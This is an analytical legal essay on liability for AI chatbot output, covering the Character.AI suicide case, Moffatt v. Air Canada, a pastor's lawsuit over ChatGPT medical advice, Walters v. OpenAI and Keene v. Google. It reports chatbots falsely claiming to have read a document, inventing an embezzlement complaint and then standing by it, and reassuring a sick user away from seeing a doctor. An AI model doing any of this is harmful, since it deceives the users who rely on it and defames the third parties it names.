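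Two briefs that outside groups offered to the court in June 2025 argue more fully for extending this protection to generated text. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, first argues that arranging words into an intelligible message is speech in the ordinary sense, whatever tool is used. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games, whose characters also respond to what the player does.

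The other brief, CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), emphasises the human decisions that shape a chatbot's answers. Developers choose the training text, pay people to grade draft answers, and write instructions about topics and tone. None of them knows what the finished chatbot will tell a given user, but the two digital-rights groups argue that this has never been a requirement. Their example is ELIZA, an early chatbot whose programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote rules for replying to certain words. If a user mentioned their mother, the program asked about the rest of the family. Weizenbaum could not have predicted every conversation, but the rules still expressed his choices.

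FIRE's most persuasive argument is that if generated text is not speech, the First Amendment would not stop a government from forbidding chatbots to criticise officials or ordering them to leave certain people out of history. This argument holds whatever one thinks a language model is.

### The company, the user and the model

Three parties could hold the right to free speech. The first is the company, which could claim to be the speaker because the answers reflect its employees' choices. This may be the most natural theory, but it weakens the company's other defences. A company that calls an answer its own expression largely gives up the Section 230 defence. It would also find it harder to argue that it made no statement, which OpenAI argued when it described ChatGPT as a private drafting tool.

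A chatbot's user could claim First Amendment protection as a listener. The amendment protects a right to receive information, and the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that this right does not require the speaker to have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court did not have to decide whether a foreign government had a right to send it. Users can also be speakers, since someone who asks a chatbot to draft wedding vows is mainly expressing their own feelings.

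Character Technologies relied only on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so it didn't have to claim the conversations with Sewell as its own speech. But the defendants weren't the listeners, and Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that if they weren't claiming to be the publishers either, their role under the First Amendment was unclear. The theory also fits false answers poorly, because someone who asks a chatbot about a stranger wants the truth and has little interest in receiving a false report of a conviction.

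Before the ruling, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) discussed whether chatbots themselves have some of the free-speech rights that people have. Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it. FIRE says it knows of no case in which anyone has argued otherwise.

### What Conway decided

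Conway first held that the company could rely on its users' rights because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could supply to them. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law against selling beer to young men.

The judge then found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". They had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. In her view, they had to show that the chatbot shared the features for which courts had protected those media, such as communicating ideas through plot and dialogue, and not just that it resembled them.

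Conway looked for guidance to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wrote that software programmed to remove posts supporting a particular view carries out a human decision about what to say. She asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if the owners instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and a heading in the order adds "at this stage".

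Conway did not hold that generated text is *not* speech, although people sometimes describe the ruling that way. It still drew plenty of criticism. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong. FIRE objects that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different. Her example was also about deleting posts, whereas Character.AI writes sentences that people read and understand. These objections seem right, and a rule that excluded all generated text from the First Amendment would be hard to defend. But the defendants had made a weak case to Conway. They argued mostly by analogy and left out the developers' own choices, which are the strongest evidence that a person expressed something.

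Garcia also argued that even if the outputs were speech, the First Amendment would not protect harmful outputs of this kind, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). Conway did not need to decide that point.

Conway allowed nearly all of the case to continue, dismissing only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. On negligence, she held that the defendants had released an app whose risks they could foresee and control. Google remained in the case because it had allegedly supplied part of the technology and known of its dangers. A user who sues over a false statement generally must have believed it. The deceptive-practices claim survived because Sewell had allegedly believed that the characters were real, though Conway noted that Garcia had not alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed.

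Her ruling on product liability matters most for later cases. American courts generally do not treat ideas or information as products, so the maker of a violent film is not liable in the way that the maker of a faulty heater is. Conway therefore treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the human mannerisms of the characters, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app".

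The company asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. Conway refused to accept the outside briefs, which she considered unhelpful for that decision, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). A week later she denied the request, partly because the case would continue even if the company won the appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

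### Settlement and bankruptcy

On January 7, 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle. Fortune (2026) reports that the agreement "in principle" covered several families' lawsuits, that its terms were undisclosed, and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the case. The case therefore ended without a trial or an appeals court decision, and its only ruling on the free-speech defence is a trial judge's refusal to decide the question at an early stage.

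Nine months later, on October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in a Delaware court, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, so the lawsuits were apparently only part of the trouble. The company kept the app running while it looked for a buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the main platform, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain of the company's legal claims. Neither sale was final in early December, because the court had scheduled its hearing for December 7 and 8.

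Filing for bankruptcy in the United States normally halts lawsuits against a company, and anyone with an unpaid claim must share what is left with the other creditors. Someone who wins against a small AI company that goes bankrupt could therefore collect very little, which gave Garcia a practical reason to sue Google as well.

### What free speech does for a false statement

Even if a higher court holds that generated text is speech, the provider of a false answer would not automatically win. CDT and EFF acknowledge that calling the output speech does not mean a chatbot can never create liability. The next question is how far the First Amendment protects false speech.

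The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, said at a meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, America's highest military decoration, though he had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under a law that made it a crime to lie about military medals, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the justices, said that a false statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. He distinguished defamation and fraud, in which the lie does some further harm that the law recognises. Two more justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds and suggested that a more limited law might be valid. The following year, Congress passed a narrower law covering people who lie about medals to obtain money or some other benefit.

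*Alvarez* would help a provider challenge a law that punished every hallucination, including a wrong date for a battle. It would help very little against a person whom a chatbot has falsely called a thief, because that person's claim rests on damage to their reputation. The First Amendment mostly makes such a claim harder to prove. Under *Sullivan* and *Gertz*, the claimant has to prove actual malice or some lesser fault, depending on who they are.

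FIRE argues that if generated text isn't speech, it can't defame anyone, because defamation requires a false statement, and making a statement is speech. This doesn't quite follow. A court could find that a company communicated a false sentence to a reader without deciding whether the Constitution protects that sentence. And if the First Amendment didn't apply, the fault rules in *Sullivan* and *Gertz* presumably wouldn't either. That would make it easier to sue over generated statements, so AI companies have more to lose than their critics if courts decide that chatbots don't produce speech.

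Search companies have had a better constitutional defence, since courts have treated the ranking of results as opinion. *Search King v. Google* (2003) concerned PageRank, Google's measure at the time of each web page's importance. Search King, an Oklahoma company, placed adverts on highly ranked sites. After Google lowered its score, Search King sued for interference with its contracts, alleging that Google had acted deliberately to harm it. A federal court dismissed the case. It held that a PageRank score was an opinion about a site's significance, that nobody could prove it false, and that the First Amendment protected it even if Google had acted out of malice.

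In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), pro-democracy activists in New York sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their writings out of its US results, allegedly at the Chinese government's request. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the claim, comparing Baidu to a newspaper editor who decides which stories to run. Ordering Baidu to include the activists' work would overrule an editorial judgment about politics.

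Both of the old search decisions protect choices about what to show and in what order, so they are a poor guide to generated answers about people. An AI Overview does contain some choices of that kind, such as which pages it cites, and "the best bakery in Tulsa" is an opinion whether a critic or a model writes it. But "Ann Lowe has a conviction for theft" is a factual claim that anyone can check against court records. A provider cannot turn such a claim into an opinion by softening the wording. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court explained that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as the bare accusation, because it implies that the speaker knows facts to support it.

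### The mushroom guide

Unlike people who have been defamed, readers who act on a false answer don't have to prove that anyone else read it, and they usually have a record of the conversation. But American courts have been very reluctant to make publishers pay for bad information.

The standard case is *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1991. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. After eating mushrooms they had picked, they became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, for product liability and negligence, and the court rejected both claims.

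For product liability, the court treated the book's paper and binding as a product but the descriptions of mushrooms as ideas. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. They also rejected negligence as a basis for liability, holding that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. They added that if they had been tempted to create such a duty, "the gentle tug of the First Amendment" would have reminded them of the harm to society.

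The negligence reasoning seems to apply poorly to a chatbot. Putnam had bought copies of the book from a British publisher and sold them in America. It had neither written nor edited the book, and checking it would have meant repeating the authors' work. An AI company has no such excuse, because its own system writes the answer. The same distinction appears in *Birmingham v. Fodor's Travel Publications* (1992), in which a honeymooner hurt while bodysurfing sued the publisher of his guidebook for not warning him about the beach. The Hawaii Supreme Court ruled for the publisher, but limited its holding to publishers that neither write nor expressly guarantee the contents.

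People who give information directly have long had a duty of care. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm to a person who reasonably relies on it. Courts have seldom applied this rule to book authors, who don't know their readers and could face claims from thousands of them. A chatbot falls between a book and a personal adviser. It serves an enormous number of people, as a popular book does, but it responds to one person's questions about one set of symptoms and may ask for more details first, which is closer to what a doctor or pharmacist does. Doctors also work largely through words, and the Supreme Court accepted in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that malpractice law is compatible with the First Amendment.

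### Generated advice as a product

Product liability could be more useful to an injured reader, because it may remove the need to prove carelessness. The court in *Winter* suggested that it might apply in some cases. It discussed earlier decisions that had treated aeronautical charts as products after errors in them led to plane crashes. It said a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was more like a book about *how to use* a compass. It added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be another exception.

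That remark was not necessary to the decision, and in 1991 the judges would have had different software in mind. Still, a claimant can argue that a chatbot is a tool. People use it to get a result, as a pilot uses a chart, and many act on the result without reading anything else. The company also controls how the chatbot is designed, sells access to it, and can more easily find out than any user how often it fails.

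False advice consists of words, and Conway's distinction in *Garcia* would exclude a claim based only on a wrong statement and the resulting injury, because that complaint is about content. The claimant would have to identify a design feature that made the error more likely or more dangerous, such as training that rewards the model for agreeing with users, or a failure to stop and refer a user to a doctor when the user mentions certain symptoms. Conway accepted a similar connection in *Garcia*, reasoning that although what the characters wrote may have harmed Sewell, those conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects in the app.

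This could make the distinction easy to avoid, because every sentence a model writes results in some way from its design, and a lawyer could describe any wrong answer as a defect in the training. Courts that want to keep *Winter* will probably require more, such as a specific safer design the company could have used without making the chatbot much less useful. That would bring product liability close to negligence, and the claimant would again have to say what the company should have done differently.

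### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A claim over false information is much simpler when a business misinforms a customer about its own terms. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which some airlines offer to grieving relatives at a reduced price. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not in fact reduce fares after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the money, and got nothing. Air Canada later offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt refused.

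Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, an online body that handles small disputes, and asked for about $880. In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which in Canadian law requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. It awarded these sums, in Canadian dollars:

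| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damages for the lost reduction | $650.88 |
| Interest | $36.14 |
| Tribunal fees | $125.00 |
| Total | $812.02 |

One of Air Canada's two main defences was that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The other defence, as the tribunal understood it, was that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its site. California later addressed the same point in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 and bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

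*Moffatt* is famous partly because it came early, and people often cite it for more than it decided. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts. Air Canada provided no evidence of how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's public release, so the false answer may not have come from a modern language model. The ruling is persuasive because the airline was the obvious authority on its own fares and had invited customers to ask about them, whereas OpenAI is not in that position when somebody asks ChatGPT about dizziness.

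### The pastor's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Winters had asked ChatGPT about his dizzy spells, one of which had made him stop mid-sermon. According to Small (2026), in *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*, the chatbot gradually stopped recommending a doctor and told him that his symptoms were "not something dangerous". It also appealed to his faith, writing that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". He spent weeks in a recliner before going to hospital in July 2025 with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs that is often fatal without treatment.

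He alleges that the advice discouraged him from seeking treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The case therefore depends less on a single wrong fact than on reassurance that built up over many conversations. That probably helps his product-liability argument, because he can point to a pattern in how the system responds to a worried user. A chatbot that recommends a doctor at first and later stops looks more like a faulty tool than a book with an error.

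*Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, by Hansen, reports that three legal organisations are involved in bringing the suit, including the Social Media Victims Law Center. The claim that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence may not add much to the case. American courts have long held that practising without a licence does not by itself prove that the treatment was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court ordered a new trial for an unlicensed chiropractor because the judge had let the jury treat his missing licence as evidence of negligence. Winters will still have to show that the advice was bad and that OpenAI should have prevented it.

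MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) quotes both sides. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for Winters, says a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. If OpenAI makes the same point in court, it will be arguing that Winters had no good reason to rely on ChatGPT's answers. A general warning seems weak against specific, repeated reassurance from the same product, but it might still reduce his damages, since California juries can lower an award according to the claimant's share of the blame.

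Winters may find causation harder to prove. Dizziness has many causes, most of them minor, and a doctor who saw him early might also have sent him home. He will need medical evidence that an earlier visit would probably have found or prevented the problem, and he will have to convince a jury that he would have gone if ChatGPT had told him to.

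## Walters v. OpenAI: a false answer that its reader did not believe

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first American defamation suit over a chatbot's answer, and it is the only one known to have ended in a ruling on the evidence. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a state trial court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment. Other providers will want to rely on her decision, because part of it rests on warnings that OpenAI shows to every user. But the journalist was a friend of Walters and had the real document, and Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

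### What Riehl asked and what he read

The journalist, Frederick Riehl, edits AmmoLand.com, a news site about guns. In 2023 he was also on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group. On May 3, 2023, SAF sued Bob Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State, alleging that his investigation of the group had violated its constitutional rights. Riehl received a press release linking to the complaint, so he knew roughly what the case was about before he opened ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what happened next, based on the chat logs and Riehl's deposition (sworn pretrial testimony).

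Riehl first pasted passages of the complaint into the chat, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat, gave it only the link, and asked for a list of the accusations. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, at first replied correctly that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents.

Riehl pasted the link again. This time ChatGPT replied that it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it did not name, of embezzlement. Riehl asked whether it could read the link and pasted it a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from the SAF", as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). The web address contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", which may have been the only information the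 model had about the document.

According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT then supplied the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*. Alan Gottlieb, who runs the foundation, had never sued Walters, and Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer or handled its money. Walters later said that the document had a case number and looked official, according to *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* (Clements, 2025).

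Riehl had seen several warnings by then. He had agreed to OpenAI's terms of use in January 2023 and again on the day of the chat, when he bought a subscription. The terms stated that answers might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and that he should check them. A notice at log-in and a line directly below the text box gave similar warnings. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional" answers.

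Riehl searched the web for accusations against Walters and found none, and the case number turned out to belong to an unrelated lawsuit. When he asked ChatGPT for news reports, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. His business partner suggested asking Gottlieb, who told Riehl the story was "completely made up". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that all this took about an hour and a half. Riehl then challenged ChatGPT, which still said the complaint appeared to be genuine. He published nothing. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts, and neither got the accusation.

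### The refusal to dismiss

Walters sued on June 5, 2023, without first asking OpenAI for a correction. After the case went to federal court and back, OpenAI asked Cason to dismiss it. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI argued that Riehl did not and could not take the answer as defamatory, that a chatbot's output is not publication, and that Walters was a public figure who couldn't show actual malice.

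Cason denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss on January 11, 2024. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* is one paragraph long and gives no reasons. Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* that Cason had presumably agreed with much of Walters's response. That may read too much into the order, because she had to assume that his allegations were true, and sixteen months later she accepted two of the three arguments OpenAI had made for dismissal. The denial mattered mainly because it led to discovery, in which OpenAI's lawyers took the testimony from Riehl and Walters that did the most to weaken the claim.

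### Whether the answer stated a fact

Under Georgia law, words are defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand them as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not. She relied on the disclaimers, ChatGPT's replies about its limits, and Riehl's experience with the product. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her as writing that such a user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". She added that this ground alone was enough for OpenAI to win, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

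This reasoning conflates what the words assert with whether the reader believes them. Riehl looked up the case number and called Gottlieb because he had read an accusation that might have been true, which someone reading about a theft in a novel would have no reason to do. Under the *Restatement*, a statement is defamatory if it tends to harm a reputation, even if the particular reader didn't believe it, and the reader's disbelief is relevant to damages. The Georgia decisions that OpenAI cited are more favorable to defendants, because they require that someone who received the statement took it as fact, so a great deal depended on what Riehl thought.

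Riehl gave mixed testimony about whether he believed the answer. OpenAI quoted him as having known at once that it was "the wrong information" and "not what the document is about". Walters quoted him calling it "very convincing" and saying, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he had not believed ChatGPT's statement that it lacked internet access, because it had later claimed to have read the link.

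Both sides may have described Riehl correctly. He knew that the text did not match the foundation's complaint against Ferguson, but for a while he suspected that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit in files that the public couldn't see. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user would have thought so. A judge deciding on summary judgment has to view the evidence in favour of the party resisting it, so if Cason meant that Riehl never took the accusation seriously, she seems to have gone further than the record allowed. One warning, about ChatGPT's 2021 cut-off, also appeared only after the accusation against Walters, so it could not have affected how Riehl first read the accusation.

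### Whether a general disclaimer is enough

Most of this ruling depends on Riehl, but the reasoning about disclaimers applies to every user, because OpenAI shows them to everyone. Goldman, who thought the lawsuit "terrible", observes that if the disclaimers keep an accusation from being a statement of fact, all litigation of this kind is over.

The precedents that OpenAI cited don't go that far. In one, a litigant had called his opponent's lawsuit a device to avoid paying a debt, and the court treated this as opinion. Another concerned a prediction that an audit "should" prove fraud, and in a third a consumer group had advised caution about a charity. In these cases, the doubt was in the statement itself. Walters pointed out that ChatGPT had stated the accusation against him flatly and that OpenAI's warnings were generic. A 2008 Georgia appeals decision also supported him. The court allowed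 a libel claim over a novel because a passage labelled "fiction" can still be libellous if readers could reasonably take it as describing a real person.

A brief from a law clinic at New York University supported neither party but opposed OpenAI on this point. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, argued that treating disclaimers as decisive would give AI companies "blanket immunity". They quoted Volokh's analogy to a newspaper, which can't report that a named man is a child molester and protect itself with a front-page warning that it sometimes makes mistakes. They argued that courts look at the whole context, including OpenAI's advertising of its models as accurate and the chat itself, in which ChatGPT first denied that it could read the link and then claimed to have read it. They conceded that if ChatGPT had only denied being able to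 read the link, a reasonable user might have treated anything further as fantasy.

Their argument is stronger. A warning that applies to every answer doesn't help a reader identify which ones to doubt, and most people who use ChatGPT for research keep using it because it is usually right. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects disclaimers to lose some of their effect as people come to trust these products more. Someone who reads a search summary, as in *Keene v. Google*, may never have agreed to any terms. A provider also has to put its disclaimer before the court. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, noted that Google had cited a disclaimer in its motion to dismiss, but that Starbuck's complaint did not mention it.

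### Negligence in building and releasing a model

Cason held that Walters would have lost even if the answer had been defamatory, because he had not shown negligence. The standard for negligence in a Georgia defamation case is what a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would have done, using the skill normal in its profession. Claimants usually need an expert to establish that standard.

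OpenAI's expert, the computer scientist Christopher Jules White, reported that a model can summarise a document accurately if the user puts the text into the prompt, but that every major model then available could also contradict its source. OpenAI had trained its models on enormous amounts of text and then used human feedback to reduce such errors. White considered it "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" in which a model might go wrong. He also thought that checking answers for accuracy as they appeared would sacrifice the speed that makes the product useful.

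Walters did not try to rebut any of this. His brief cited White's report for its admissions about hallucinations, but he offered no expert of his own. The brief also asserted that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI's brief had a section denying it. Cason therefore had evidence from only one side, and she found that OpenAI had exercised reasonable care through its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce errors and its warnings.

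Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every false answer "no matter the care it took". That is strict liability, which *Gertz* rules out, at least on matters of public concern. This part of the decision seems right, and it should protect any provider if the plaintiff proves only that language models hallucinate.

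The finding that OpenAI took reasonable care is much less useful to other companies because it depends on uncontested evidence about a model from 2023. Being ahead of competitors also doesn't prove that a company was careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for a loss at sea because their boats had no working radios, even though most of the trade did without them. Defamation law gives professional custom more weight, but a custom is hard to identify when the defendant leads a young industry. Goldman thinks OpenAI will in effect set its own standard, while smaller companies struggle to meet it.

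Musser and colleagues suggest how a better-prepared claimant could proceed. They borrow a requirement from product liability: the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that was technically and commercially feasible at the time and would have prevented the harm. They also compare monitoring a released model to supervising employees. ChatGPT falsely called Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who threatened to sue, a convicted briber. OpenAI filtered out the claim when he complained, so it had at least some control over individual statements.

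Walters could have made at least two arguments of this kind. He could have asked why a paying customer was still getting answers from GPT-3.5 after OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. A study cited in the clinic's brief found fabricated citations in 18% of GPT-4's outputs, against 55% for GPT-3.5. A more modest argument, based on the chat itself, is that OpenAI knew this version couldn't open links and could perhaps have added a simple check that refused every request to summarise one, including the second and third requests in the chat. An expert would have to assess whether such a check would have worked reliably in 2023, and the clinic itself doubted that OpenAI could have prevented the answers about Walters.

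### Actual malice

Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. Walters has two nationally syndicated shows, calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights", and testified that he has an audience of 1.2 million for each quarter-hour.

Walters's objection was a good one, because the controversy that makes someone a limited public figure must have existed before the defamatory statement. He argued that there had been no dispute about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT's false answer. As a comparison, he cited the collapse of the energy company Enron, which was a public controversy about fraud, not energy. OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly, as the work of gun-rights organisations, and argued that an accusation of stealing from one would affect how far people trusted Walters as an advocate.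 Georgia courts tend to define controversies broadly. The same dispute is likely to come up whenever a model invents a scandal about a moderately well-known person.

Walters argued that OpenAI's disclaimers were evidence of malice, because a company that constantly warned users that its answers might be false must have known it was spreading falsehoods. He called ChatGPT "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" who passes on a story while admitting it may not be true. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

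Knowing that a tool makes mistakes is different from knowing that it would make a specific one, as Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* objected when the suit was new. Every newspaper editor knows that tomorrow's paper will contain errors. No one at OpenAI had seen the accusation before Riehl did, and Cason cited the company's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors as further evidence against recklessness. This reasoning would help almost any provider that has received no complaint about the statement at issue.

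OpenAI argued for a broader rule, under which a claimant must identify a particular employee who knew that the statement was probably false. It suggested that a "computer output" could hardly ever meet this test. Musser and colleagues replied that employees can be reckless in designing a model even if they never see its answers. Their example was a developer who deliberately trains a model on 4chan, a message board notorious for conspiracy theories about politicians, knowing what it will then produce about them. They would also find actual malice where a company could filter out a specific falsehood, had credible notice of it, and did nothing. Walters couldn't use that argument, because he sued before telling OpenAI about the error.

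### Damages

At Walters's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him to confirm that he was not claiming to have been harmed, and he answered, "That is correct." Nobody had suggested to him that they believed the story. He had told friends about the "massive" publicity that the lawsuit brought him.

Walters asked instead for presumed damages, because ChatGPT had accused him of a crime. Cason held that his admission had rebutted the presumption. Walters had also argued that a falsehood shown to one subscriber was a private matter, citing the Supreme Court's 1985 decision about a credit report sent to five subscribers. Cason held that the accusation concerned a matter of public interest, so presumed damages required actual malice. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had not first requested a correction, as Georgia law requires. He argued that a request would have been pointless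 because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract a statement from a finished chat.

This is the most secure part of the judgment and the one that depends most on Walters's own circumstances. A claimant who lost a job or a contract because of a generated answer would not make the admission that Walters made. His claim would probably have failed in England too. Tedone notes that the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only recipient did not believe the statement.

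Accounts differ on whether the court ruled on publication. Bar and Bench reports that the answer failed this requirement because Riehl never passed it on, but Loeb & Loeb and Goldman describe a ruling on meaning, fault and damages only. Communication to one person is ordinarily enough for publication. OpenAI had raised the point in a footnote and told Cason that she did not need to decide it.

### Escaping liability by admitting error

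The obvious objection to the decision is that it seems to reward a company for admitting its product is unreliable. OpenAI's warnings helped it on the issues of meaning, negligence and actual malice, even though the person ChatGPT describes never sees them and has not agreed to the terms of use.

AEI (2025) defends the result as sound policy, arguing that Cason's reasoning encourages companies to warn users repeatedly and to put as much effort as they can into research and training that reduces errors. A newspaper that repeats a chatbot's libel would still face a serious risk of liability, which gives journalists a reason to check.

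That reply works for negligence, where Cason relied on OpenAI's efforts as well as its warnings. A company that only issued warnings could not expect the same finding. But her ruling on meaning did not depend on those efforts, and she considered that ruling sufficient by itself. A careless company could therefore print the same disclaimer and cite it. The best way to avoid that result is to read her phrase "a reasonable user like Riehl" literally, as someone who knew the subject, had the real complaint, and had recognized fabricated answers from ChatGPT before.

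Suppose instead that an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and reads that she once embezzled from a charity. The employer has seen the same warnings as Riehl but has no document to compare with the answer, and it is easier to interview somebody else than to spend time checking. No newspaper has repeated the accusation, so the applicant has nobody to sue except the chatbot's developer, and she may never find out why she was turned down.

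### No appeal

The ABA Journal reported that after the ruling, Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, said they were "considering our options". Walters later told Clements that he had decided not to appeal because he lacked the resources for a long legal fight. Cason's decision therefore stands, but it does not bind other courts, in Georgia or elsewhere, because it is a trial court ruling.

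## Keene v. Google: false statements in a search summary

In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Chicago, declined to apply the reasoning of *Walters* to Google's AI Overviews. The summaries had allegedly described Jimmy Keene, an author and television producer, as a murderer serving a life sentence. Google argued that readers would not take such text as fact, and cited Judge Cason's ruling for OpenAI in *Walters*. Judge Durkin reasoned that people who type a name into Google are looking for facts and have no particular reason to doubt the answer. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, before either side had to produce evidence.

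### The informant and the killer

In 1997 Keene pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year prison sentence. The FBI wanted evidence against another prisoner, the suspected serial killer Larry Hall, and Keene agreed to act as an informant in exchange for a pardon. The authorities later expunged the conviction from his record. He wrote a memoir about the experience, which Apple TV adapted as the series *Black Bird*.

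Volokh's extracts from the opinion on Reason set out four AI Overviews that Keene says appeared between May 24 and June 27, 2025:

| Search | What the AI Overview stated about Keene | Result of the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | "serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions" | Claim continues |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | "serving a life sentence without parole for the murders of three women" | Claim continues |
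| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | "was convicted of drug trafficking" | Claim dismissed |
| "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" | "serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina" | Claim continues |

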